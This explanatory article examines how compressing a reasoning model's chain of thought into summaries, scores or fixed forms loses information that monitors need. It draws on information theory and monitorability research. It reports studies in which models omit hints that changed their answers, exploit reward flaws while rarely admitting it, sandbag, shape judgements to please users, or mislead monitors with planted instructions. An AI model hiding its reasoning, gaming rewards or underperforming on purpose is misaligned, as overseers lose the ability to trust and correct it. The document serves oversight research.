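# What is lost when a reasoning model's analysis is compressed for a downstream controller or monitor

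## What is being compressed, for whom, and what counts as a loss?

A reasoning model is a language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes out intermediate reasoning before answering or acting. This text is called its chain of thought or reasoning trace, and much of it is rough work. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, Claude restates the question, tries different approaches, checks its work and abandons the approaches that fail. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1, describes how o1 learned in this way to catch its mistakes and change course.

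OpenAI tells developers that a reasoning trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) for one response. Controllers and monitors often receive far less. A controller is the program, model or machine that acts on the analysis. A monitor is a person or model that reads evidence about the reasoning model's behaviour to flag problems.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching its actions and outputs alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends monitoring reasoning traces as one of several layers of defence, but cautions that a trace may not perfectly reflect the model's internal computation.

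### From the trace to the receiver

In this invented case, a hospital uses a reasoning model to advise on infusions of an invented drug. A patient's blood pressure is falling, and the ward asks for a dose. The model finds a weight of 80 kg in the patient's file and multiplies it by the standard 0.1 mg per kilogram per hour, which gives 8 mg per hour. It then finds that the weight was recorded two years ago and that a nurse's note from this morning describes the patient as very thin. It reasons that if the weight is wrong, the dose must be halved, and nobody should raise it until someone has weighed the patient. It rejects waiting for the scale before starting because the pressure is falling too fast, and rules out a second drug because of a kidney result from this morning. The message to the infusion pump has three fields: start infusion, 8 mg per hour, confidence 0.9.

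*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an overseer might see into four tiers, by distance from the model's own workings: the internal computation, the raw trace, a processed or summarised trace, and the explanation on a user's screen. Each step outward can lose information or distort it. In deployed systems, the infusion advice could have been shortened in at least five places.

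The model may write less. OpenAI lets developers set how much effort a model spends on reasoning, and the lower settings trade thoroughness for speed and fewer tokens. Training can also shorten reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, lists length penalties, which reward shorter reasoning during training, among the pressures that could make traces less useful to a monitor. A terser model might multiply 80 by 0.1 and stop. The doubt about the old record would then be missing from the trace, whether or not it influenced the answer.

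Next, a second model may summarise the trace. Anthropic's interface never returns Claude's raw chain of thought. It returns a summary written by a different model, and the newer Claude models omit even that unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also offers only summaries, on request, but *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providers of raw reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor needs to judge how sure the model was, and may make the argument look more coherent than it was. They did not test this, as their experiments cover only raw traces and internal activations. For the infusion, such a summary might read "dose calculated from body weight at the standard rate", which is tidier than the trace but omits the problem.

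A fixed format removes more. In Li and colleagues' test of monitors, for example, each model on a jury read an analysis of a possible security flaw and filled in fields for whether the flaw exists, what type it is and whether an attacker could exploit it. A majority vote on each field, followed by a fixed rule, reduced the analysis to one of three labels: correct, partially correct or incorrect. A form like the pump's, with an action, a dose and a number, has no field for the conditions under which the action applies.

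Agents, meaning models that work through many steps with tools, face a further cut, because their working record eventually outgrows the length the model can read. *Compaction* is the replacement of the earlier part of that record with a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) sets out the mechanism. Let ℓ(H) be the length of the history H in tokens, L the model's limit, and α the fraction of the limit that serves as the trigger. When

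ℓ(H) ≥ αL

a compactor turns H into a shorter text, and the system uses that text in place of H from then on. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and α at 0.8, compaction would start at 160,000. Suppose the infusion model looks after the patient through the night. Its warning about the scale might sit in the stretch of record that the compactor replaces at three in the morning, and in that case the model itself loses the warning, along with any outside reader.

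Finally, the receiver may see only part of the available record. Guan and colleagues test monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything. An actions-only monitor on the ward would see the order to the pump but nothing about the weight.

A monitor may fail to use the information in a trace even when it reads all of it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the original code, the full trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and asked it to judge each security analysis. On analyses by the model DeepSeek-14B, the jury gave the same label as the human reviewers 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time. Across all three models whose analyses were judged, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. One error it missed was the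 claim that null characters inside a string would make a program overflow its memory. This cannot happen because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. An independent human expert given the same inputs agreed moderately well with the original human labels, while the jury agreed only slightly with either, so the fault lay in how the jury used its evidence. Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better.

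These failures need different repairs. If the model never wrote down its doubt about the weight, a better summary can't recover it. If the doubt was in the trace but a summariser or a form removed it, the fix is to change the summary or the form. If the pharmacist had the whole trace on screen and missed the line, sending more text could make things worse.

### Five kinds of missing content

The pump's message omits nearly everything in the trace, but the omissions do not all matter in the same way.

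| Kind of content | In the infusion trace | What a reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Falling blood pressure; 0.1 mg × 80 kg | Check the arithmetic, or whether the treatment fits the patient |
| The source of a doubt | The weight may be wrong | See that a scale would settle the matter |
| Conditions and prohibitions | Halve the dose if the weight is wrong; do not raise it before weighing | Correct the dose when a new weight comes in |
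| Rejected alternatives | Waiting for the scale; the second drug | Avoid returning to an option the model had ruled out |
| Where each fact came from | Weight from a two-year-old record; kidney result from this morning | Tell a stale fact from a fresh one |

The confidence score doesn't cover the second row, though it appears to. A score of 0.9 indicates that some doubt remains, but not what the doubt is about. A nurse can resolve doubt about the patient's weight in two minutes, while doubt about the diagnosis may require a specialist, yet the score is the same in both cases.

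The last row overlaps with the second here because the old record made the model hesitate. The rows would differ if the model had taken the 80 kg at face value. It would then have no uncertainty to report, but a pharmacist who could see the date on the record might well doubt the figure.

Sometimes a designer cuts this material on purpose. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) includes the instructions it gives to a model that summarises a longer trace one segment at a time. The summariser must return only the segment's most important conclusion, including any equation or number that forms the main finding. That is sensible for a mathematics problem, since few people need the details of a failed substitution once they have the proof. In the infusion case the dead end is worth keeping, because the next doctor may consider the second drug and would want the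 kidney result that ruled it out as well as the conclusion.

Conditions and prohibitions appear especially likely to be lost. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

Whether an omission counts as a loss depends on who or what receives the message. The pump, as the controller, needs only the three fields that specify what to do. The pharmacist, who monitors the orders, needs to know the reasoning, because the order looks the same whether 80 kg is right or wrong. The pharmacist could work with the full trace, but the pump accepts a rate in milligrams per hour and couldn't use several pages of prose. If the pump were connected to a scale in the bed, it would also need the rule about halving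 the dose.

### An accurate summary of an unfaithful trace

So far we have assumed that the trace gives the model's real grounds. Faithfulness is how accurately the stated reasoning reflects what produced the decision. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that nobody can observe this match directly, so researchers estimate it from the model's behaviour.

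In a variant of the invented case, the ward's request also mentions that the senior consultant favours 8 mg per hour, and this remark settles the model's answer. The trace contains only the calculation from body weight. A summariser condenses it to "8 mg per hour, from the standard rate and the recorded weight". A reader would conclude that a new weight would change the model's advice, but it might not, because the model didn't base its decision on the weight. Checking summaries against traces cannot catch this kind of error, because the summary reports the trace accurately.

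A claim that an expert endorses an answer can change a model's choice. Li and colleagues added a line to 398 multiple-choice questions stating that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose that option on 112 of them, including 48 it had answered correctly without the line. Li and colleagues found that most of the traces they examined mentioned the expert, but they point out that a mention does not establish that the trace describes how the line affected the answer.

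Monitorability, by contrast, is how well a monitor can detect a given feature of a model's behaviour from the evidence available to it. Guan and colleagues stress that it depends on both what the output contains and what the monitor can extract. In their example, a model's output is faithful but in French, and the monitor knows no French. The output may contain everything the monitor needs, but the monitor can't understand it.

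What counts as a loss also depends on the question being asked. In the altered infusion case, a pharmacist could tell from the trace that the model's stated calculation relied on an unverified weight, but not that the consultant's preference decided the matter. For this reason, Guan and colleagues argue that most practical oversight doesn't require a trace to be faithful throughout. It only needs to be informative about the property the monitor is looking for. That seems right for a monitor with a specific question, but such a trace is less helpful to an investigator who wants to know, after an accident, why the model did what it did.

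### Why developers compress

Compressing reasoning saves the customer money when the model writes less, but not when the provider summarizes or hides what it wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic both bill for the full reasoning trace as output tokens, even if the customer sees only a summary or nothing at all. Hiding the reasoning can save time, since Anthropic notes that the final answer starts arriving sooner when the summary is left out, at the same price. Compaction is used because of the length limit. People also have limited time to read, and *When the Chain Breaks* gives reducing information overload as one purpose of providers' summaries.

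Another reason is that developers want to keep raw reasoning private. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep monitoring possible as reasons for hiding the chains of thought. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities for their own models. It says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

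Safety is also an argument for keeping raw chains of thought private. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish them, because public scrutiny would push developers to train models to make their reasoning look good, which would make it less useful to a monitor. OpenAI argued similarly that monitoring o1 would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the trace to comply with policy or please users. Keeping the trace private favours monitors inside the company. The developer can read it, but a hospital that buys access to the model may have to check an infusion using only a summary, or no reasoning text at all.

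## Why can a message be enough for the task and still fail the monitor?

Three fields are enough for the infusion pump to do its job, but the pharmacist who checks the order needs more. Information theory, the mathematics of messages that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has exact terms for this difference.

In a second invented case, the hospital has the reasoning model decide on requests for the drug, and a dispensing program releases the drug whenever it receives the word "approve". In one month the model approves 1,000 requests. For 100 of them, the model relied on a claim that nobody verified, such as a body weight from an old record. The traces show which 100. The monitor is an auditor in the hospital pharmacy who receives only the word "approve".

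### How much the message leaves open

*Entropy* measures how uncertain someone is about a question. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A lopsided question has less, because a guess usually succeeds. Let Y stand for whether an approval rests on an unverified claim, and p(y) for the probability of each answer. Then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the auditor's uncertainty is about 0.47 bits per case. The word "approve" doesn't reduce it, because all 1,000 messages are the same and the auditor has to give every case the same 10% chance of trouble.

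*Mutual information* is the amount by which a message M reduces the uncertainty on average:

I(Y;M) = H(Y) − H(Y|M)

Here H(Y|M) is the entropy that remains once the reader knows M. For the word "approve", the mutual information is zero.

Now suppose a summariser reads each trace and adds a one-bit warning when it finds an unverified claim. It flags 70% of the 100 affected approvals and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900.

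| | Affected | Not affected | Total | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 45 | 115 | 61% |
| Not flagged | 30 | 855 | 885 | 3.4% |
| All approvals | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A flagged case is actually more uncertain than it was before, at 0.97 bits, because 61% is close to an even chance. An unflagged case has only 0.21 bits left, and there are far more of those. The average is

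H(Y|M) = 0.115 × 0.97 + 0.885 × 0.21 ≈ 0.30 bits

so the warning carries about 0.17 of the original 0.47 bits.

A warning of the same length that was always right would carry all 0.47 bits, so brevity alone doesn't explain the auditor's problem. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on feedback for training language models, states that a signal cannot carry more information than its entropy, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no signal. Such a signal can answer one yes-or-no question, but like the pump's confidence score, it can't show which claim is in doubt, because traces with quite different faults would all produce the same flag.

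Readers rarely start from nothing, however. If the auditor already has the request that went to the model, X, what matters is how much the message adds to it. This is the *conditional mutual information*:

I(Y;M|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,M)

The warning would add nothing if every request showed the date of the weight and old weights were the only unverified claims the model relied on, because the auditor could then find the 100 cases without it.

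Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use this quantity to cap what a monitor can gain from a trace. They compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the trace Z with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy, δ, obeys

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

With no information there is no gain, but the ceiling can be very loose. For the warning without the prompt, it is 48 percentage points (the formula takes information in nats, 0.117 here). An auditor who clears every case is right 90% of the time, and one who trusts the warning is right 92.5% of the time, so the actual gain is 2.5 points. That figure understates the benefit, because the first auditor finds none of the affected cases and the second finds 70.

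### Processing cannot add information

A better summariser might raise the 70%, but there is a limit to what any summariser can do. Let Z be the trace and M any message computed from Z alone. The three then form a chain, Y → Z → M, in which M depends on Y only through Z, and the *data-processing inequality* holds:

I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;Z)

Anyone with the trace could produce the message by the same processing, so the message can't contain any information about Y that the trace lacks. The same applies at every later step, so a label computed from a summary contains no more information about Y than the summary does. No summary can therefore recover a doubt that had no effect on the trace.

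The limit applies only when the summariser works from Z alone. A summariser that can also open the patient's record may report that the weight is two years old even if the trace never mentioned the date. It has then gathered new information, so the limit becomes the combined information in the trace and the record.

### Sufficient for what?

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the message keeps everything the trace held about Y, and statisticians then call the message *sufficient* for Y. Sufficiency depends on the question. The word "approve" is sufficient for deciding whether to release the drug, because the dispensing program would do the same thing if it had the whole trace. But the word keeps none of the 0.47 bits the trace held about the auditor's question.

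The gap becomes systematic when designers aim for the shortest message that will do. Among all sufficient representations of some data, the *minimal* sufficient one holds the least information about its source, by the definition that Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, use. Contrastive learning trains a model by matching two views of the same data, such as a video and its soundtrack. What the two views share is enough to identify a person, they point out, but not to track an object. They prove that the minimal representation of one view, v₁, falls short on a later task T by exactly

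I(v₁;T|v₂)

which is the information about T that the first view holds and the second view, v₂, does not. The result carries over to the hospital if the trace takes the place of the first view, the action the place of the second, and the auditor's question the place of the task. The shortest message that is sufficient for the action loses everything the trace holds about the reasons beyond what the action itself reveals. For the 1,000 approvals that is the full 0.47 bits.

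Some researchers treat this kind of minimal message as the goal for reasoning itself. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, posit that an ideal chain of thought is the minimal sufficient statistic of the prompt for predicting the answer. They build on a principle called the information bottleneck, under which, as *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) explains, the best compression preserves only what is relevant to predicting a target. Their training objective is to maximise

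I(Z;A|X) − β I(X;Z)

where X is the prompt, Z the trace and A the correct answer. The first term rewards the trace for what it adds to the prompt in predicting the answer. The second charges for whatever the trace carries over from the prompt, at a price set by β. A remark that the weight is two years old comes from the prompt, so it incurs the charge, and it earns something back only if it helps the model reach the correct answer. That is a reasonable bargain for anyone who is paying for answers. The auditor's question doesn't appear in the formula.

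*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of thought as a representation that a model learns for one task, producing an output that earns a high reward, and that a monitor reuses for another, predicting some property of the model's behaviour. Machine-learning researchers call this reuse transfer. It works when training for the original task happens to keep the information that the new task needs, in a form the new reader can use. Zamir and colleagues (2018) studied transfer across 26 visual tasks and found that success varied widely between pairs of tasks. So it's unsurprising that monitors do well with chains of thought in some settings and badly in others. Ordinary training doesn't reward the model for keeping a distinction that only a monitor needs, and a reward for brevity encourages the model to drop it.

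Nobody can list in advance every question a monitor will be used to answer. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose that traces keep as much information as possible about the model's output. Their training method rewards traces for this, and it restored part of the monitorability that compression had removed. The proposal suits a monitor used to check what the model did or is about to do, but it seems to suit the auditor less well. All 1,000 approvals have the same output, so if the model would approve either way, a trace that mentions the unverified claim is no more informative about the output than one that omits it.

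The information-theoretic framework in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* makes this boundary explicit. It assumes that the monitored property is a function of the output and perhaps the prompt, as it is when a monitor asks whether a piece of code bypasses its tests. With O for the output, the information in the trace then splits in two:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The first part concerns the monitored property, and the second concerns everything else about the output. A trace can therefore contain a lot of information about the output but none about the property, which is why Anwar and colleagues call information about the output necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. In the approvals case, it isn't even necessary. The same request can lead to the same word for good or bad reasons, so the auditor's Y is not a function of the output, and a trace can contain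 a lot of information about Y while giving the auditor no new information about O.

### Which errors count

A message with more bits isn't always more useful. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, uses a definition under which one experiment, or source of evidence, is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows any level of expected loss that the other allows.

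*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) sets out Blackwell's theorem, which gives a simple test for comparing signals in general. Signal A is at least as useful as signal B for every decision exactly when B is a *garbling* of A, meaning that someone could produce B by processing A, perhaps with added noise, without looking at the world again. One direction is easy to prove, because a person who has A can always produce B and then act as they would have acted on B. The converse is much harder, and in 1951 Blackwell had proved it only for questions with two possible states.

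Every message computed from a trace is a garbling of that trace, so for an ideal reader the full trace is at least as good as any summary, score or form, whatever the decision. Two different summaries of the same trace often can't be ranked this way, because neither is a garbling of the other.

Suppose the hospital could replace its warning with a more sensitive one, which catches 90 of the 100 affected approvals but wrongly marks 180 of the other 900. It carries only 0.14 bits, against 0.17 for the original. Whether it is worse depends on what the auditor stands to lose:

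| | Missed cases | Needless checks | Cost if a miss equals one needless check | Cost if a miss equals twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original warning | 30 | 45 | 75 | 645 |
| More sensitive warning | 10 | 180 | 190 | 380 |

An auditor who fears an overdose should choose the warning with fewer bits. According to *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953), when a question has only two possible states, two warnings can be compared using only the two kinds of error, which are mistaking the first state for the second and the second for the first.

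A signal can carry more bits than another and still be less useful for a decision. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, the world is in one of three states and the decision-maker chooses between two actions. In one state nothing is at stake. In each of the other two, a different action is right and pays 1. The decision-maker earns 0.375 on average with a signal that carries 0.66 bits about the state, but 0.5 with a signal that carries 0.31 bits. The 0.66-bit signal is good at identifying the state in which nothing is at stake, which doesn't help with the choice. A long summary that describes the model's routine arithmetic in detail could fail to help an auditor for the same reason.

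*Rate-distortion theory* starts from the designer's side and asks how short a message can be if some loss is acceptable. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, give the standard formula, which for a trace Z and a message M reads

Rate(ε) = min I(Z;M) such that D(Z,M) ≤ ε

The minimum runs over all ways of producing M from Z. D is the *distortion*, which measures how bad the loss is, and ε is the most distortion the designer will accept. The theory gives the smallest message for a given D, but the designer has to choose D, and that choice determines what information is lost.

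Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with coin tosses. A full record of 1,000 fair tosses takes 1,000 bits, but a reader who cares only about the number of heads needs at most 10. The shorter record gives that reader everything they need, but someone who later wants to know whether all the heads came at the end can't tell from it.

For the approvals, if D counts only wrong releases by the dispensing program, the word "approve" is a perfect message. If D measures the auditor's remaining uncertainty about unverified claims, a perfect message needs another 0.47 bits per case. A theorem by Dubois and colleagues implies that each bit of uncertainty the auditor accepts then reduces the required message length by exactly one bit. The original warning leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty, so a message that leaves the same amount could need as few as 0.17 additional bits.

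Again, designers don't know every future question. Dubois and colleagues deal with this by defining distortion as the worst loss over a set of tasks, then asking the designer to specify which changes to the data make no difference to any of them. The compressor can safely discard those differences. In a photograph, a slight change in brightness might qualify. In a reasoning trace, a change in the exact wording of a step might qualify too, but a change in the date recorded with a body weight would not.

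### A reader of limited ability

The data-processing inequality and Blackwell's theorem both apply to an ideal reader, who extracts everything a text contains without effort. Such a reader would never do worse with the full trace than with a compressed version of it. But real readers can do worse with more text, and some automated monitors have performed better with selected excerpts than with full transcripts.

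Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain how this is possible. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted messages hold a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To an ordinary reader they are worth almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. The reader's uncertainty about Y after seeing a text T is

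H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[T](Y)

where f[T](Y) is the probability that rule f, having seen T, gives to the true answer. The penalty −log f grows as that probability shrinks, and the minimum picks the best rule the reader has. (Strictly it is an infimum, in case no single rule is best.) *Usable information* is the resulting drop in uncertainty:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

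If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing a text can increase its usable information. For example, decryption turns a text with almost no usable information into one with plenty. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because the processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use.

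Suppose the pharmacy auditor receives all 1,000 full traces but has time only to skim them. At best, the auditor spots 40 of the 100 affected approvals and wrongly suspects 90 of the others. The traces contain 0.47 bits per case, but the auditor gets only about 0.04 bits from skimming them, compared with 0.17 from the one-bit warning. A reader with enough time should prefer the traces, because the warning is a garbling of them, but this auditor is better off with the warning.

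In Xu and colleagues' theory, extra text never hurts on average, because the reader can always ignore it. But *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the theory's measure can be negative for a single instance, meaning the model would have predicted better without the input. A real monitor also may not use the best rule available to it, or know when to ignore a passage.

Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall of a real monitor into two parts. The *information gap* arises when the monitor cannot work out from the trace what the model will do, as might happen if the model reasoned in a private code. The *elicitation error* arises when the monitor would fail to recognise the misbehaviour even if it knew exactly what the model did. They expect the elicitation error to dominate with current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. As examples, they cite monitors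 distracted by misleading justifications and monitors hijacked by instructions planted in the text. Selection could help with such failures if it leaves out the justification and keeps the suspicious step, but it doesn't help a monitor that can't decode that step.

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan et al., 2025) measured the effect of selection on a related task, answering questions about long documents. Smaller models condensed the documents, and larger models answered from the condensed text. On a set of synthetic clinical records, summaries by models with 7 to 8 billion parameters led to answers 4 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's own. On company filings, answers based on summaries by models of that size were 97% as accurate as GPT-4o's. Summarisers with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters did far worse on both sets, and enlarging the summariser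 helped more than enlarging the model that read the summary. Of the summaries that failed, 36% contained a wrong answer, 33% contained no answer, and the rest contained an incomplete one.

In these tests the summariser was given the question before it wrote the summary. An auditor who always asks about unverified claims could have the same advantage, if the summariser is good enough to find them. But a summary written for that question would leave out the kidney result that ruled out the second drug, so the hospital would still need the full trace to answer other questions.

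## How much of the model's reasoning is in the text to begin with?

A summary, score or form made from a trace cannot recover reasoning the model never wrote down, so it helps to know how much the full trace leaves out.

Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they change something in the model's input, check whether its answers change, and look for the cause in the trace.

### Planting a cause

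In a *hint test*, experimenters ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue added, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the options. If the answer switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and the experimenters search the trace for any sign of the cue.

One pair of answers isn't enough, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Suppose the experimenters put the infusion question to the model 30 times without the consultant's remark, and it recommends 8 mg per hour 6 times. With the remark, it recommends 8 mg 24 times out of 30. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call the difference between the two rates the total effect:

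TE = p₁ − p₀ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

About 6 of the 24 answers would probably have been 8 mg anyway, so the remark accounts for the other 18, or 75% (TE/p₁). If 9 of the traces mention the remark, it appears in at most half of the traces where it changed the answer.

Li and colleagues' questions with an endorsed wrong option were a test of this kind. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a better-known one. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and an answer that the model seemed to have obtained without permission. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint in its trace 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also trained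 a model in environments where a planted flaw let it earn rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the environments it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of its traces.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied later in 2025 that such traces could still be highly informative. It used clues that took some work to apply, so that a model couldn't simply copy the answer. The models nearly always wrote that work down. Even when a model misrepresented the clue's role in its trace, a detector could almost always identify from the trace whether the model had used the clue.

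The two results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues counted acknowledgements and METR measured what a reader could work out. A trace might never mention the hint but reach the hinted answer without any calculation that leads there, which is suspicious. Some omissions are also harmless. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace is not completely faithful, but any monitor that knows the multiplication table can follow it.

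### Predicting the model's other answers

A *simulatability test* is broader than a hint test, which covers only the causes that experimenters think to plant. An observer, either a person or another model, sees a question and the model's answer and predicts how the model will answer related questions. For the infusion, the related questions might involve a patient who weighs 60 kg, a request with no remark from the consultant, or a normal kidney result. The experimenters compare predictions made with and without the trace, much as Anwar and colleagues compare ideal monitors with and without it.

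If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the trace and A₁ the accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The denominator is the observer's initial error rate. An observer whose accuracy rises from 70% to 85% makes half as many errors, so the gain is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. Without the denominator, a rise from 50% to 55% would count the same as a rise from 90% to 95%, although the first removes a tenth of the errors and the second removes half.

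The gain can also be negative. In the variant where the consultant's remark determined the dose, an observer who believed the trace's calculation from body weight would predict 6 mg for a 60 kg patient, but the model would still recommend 8 mg. If reading the trace lowered the observer's accuracy from 70% to 58%, the gain would be −0.4.

The result depends on which related questions the experimenters choose. If the remark appears in all of them and the weight never changes, the observer will correctly predict 8 mg each time, and the test won't reveal that the trace gave the wrong reason. A good trace can also score low if the observer is weak.

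### Scoring a monitor

Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, wanted one number for how well a monitor can detect a property of a model's behaviour. Accuracy is a poor choice when the property is rare, as it was for the auditor who cleared all 1,000 approvals and was right 90% of the time. Their score, *g-mean-squared*, multiplies the share of affected cases that the monitor catches by the share of unaffected cases that it clears:

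g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

(The geometric mean of two rates is the square root of their product, hence the name.) For the hospital's approvals and the two warnings already described, the scores are:

| Monitor | Affected cases caught | Unaffected cases cleared | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears everything | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| Original warning | 70% | 95% | 92.5% | 0.665 |
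| More sensitive warning | 90% | 80% | 81% | 0.72 |

A monitor that flags everything also scores zero, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common the problem is, which makes tests easier to compare but can hide how many false alarms someone has to review. If only 10 of 10,000 approvals rested on an unverified claim, the more sensitive warning would still score 0.72, but the auditor would have to review 1,998 false alarms to find 9 real cases.

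For hint tests, Guan and colleagues score with the ratio TE/p₁ to account for answers that would have matched the hint anyway. They exclude questions on which the hint had no positive effect, since a monitor would have nothing to detect. At first, they kept every question with a measured effect above zero, but when a hint has no real effect, the measured effect will still be above zero about half the time by chance. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a question qualifies and the other 40% to compute its score, so that the same random variation can't affect both.

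### Reasoning length, model size and training

OpenAI ran 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that most of the leading reasoning models of late 2025 were fairly monitorable. Some of the evaluations were hint tests. In others, the monitor had to identify which of a few known routes a model had taken to a solution, or judge whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

Monitorability rose when OpenAI's researchers raised a model's reasoning effort, letting it reason for longer. Chen and colleagues found that the traces without an acknowledgement were longer, but they compared traces produced under the same settings, where extra length may reflect a harder question or a roundabout justification. The two findings therefore need not conflict. Training a model to be brief is a different intervention from changing its reasoning effort, and its effects need separate evidence.

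Larger models do more computation for each token, so they have more opportunity to work something out without writing it down. To study this, OpenAI trained a series of models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra cost of using the smaller model a monitorability tax. However, each model was trained only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

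Over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level. One test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, appeared to show a decline late in training, but Guan and colleagues later attributed it to chance. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, and the test was counting ordinary mistakes as sandbagging that the monitor had missed. When the researchers selected questions more strictly, too few remained after about step 600 to report a score.

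The weakest result was very low monitorability on Scruples, a task that tests whether a monitor can tell when a model is shaping its judgement to please the user. The consultant's remark is a similar case, so a hospital would have reason to worry about this result.

Asking the model follow-up questions can recover some of the reasoning it didn't write down. OpenAI's researchers kept the question, trace and answer in the model's context and asked, for example, whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly, but it helped less when the monitor saw the model's reply without the new reasoning behind it. Because the model has to generate new text, this method requires access to the model and its reasoning, which a customer who receives only a summary may not have.

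### Correct answers with invalid working

In these tests, the monitor looks for evidence of a particular property. A trace can also have a more basic fault, where the working doesn't support the answer. Software can't easily check for this in ordinary prose, so in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial school mathematics problems whose generator records exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained small models, the size of GPT-2 (2019), on problems with up to 15 operations, always with correct working and no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on longer problems, 4,096 at each length.

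| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

One of the problems, about the organs of manatees in a salt marsh, shows how a wrong step can go unnoticed. The number of manatees in the marsh and the number of salivary glands in each manatee are both 21, so a model that adds the manatees instead of the glands still gets the right total. Of the 750 invalid traces on the hardest problems, 384 had no errors in format or arithmetic, and only a comparison with the original problem showed that they were invalid. A monitor that saw these traces without the problem would have had no reason to flag them.

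The text can help a model even when it makes no sense to a reader. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on reasoning traces in which the first 30% of the sentences were a jumble of tokens. Its own traces contained similar jumbles and none passed the checks, yet it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. Another model was trained on traces that belonged to different problems. It solved 82% of problems within the training range, compared with 88% for the model trained without traces, so the mismatched traces seem to have been useless.

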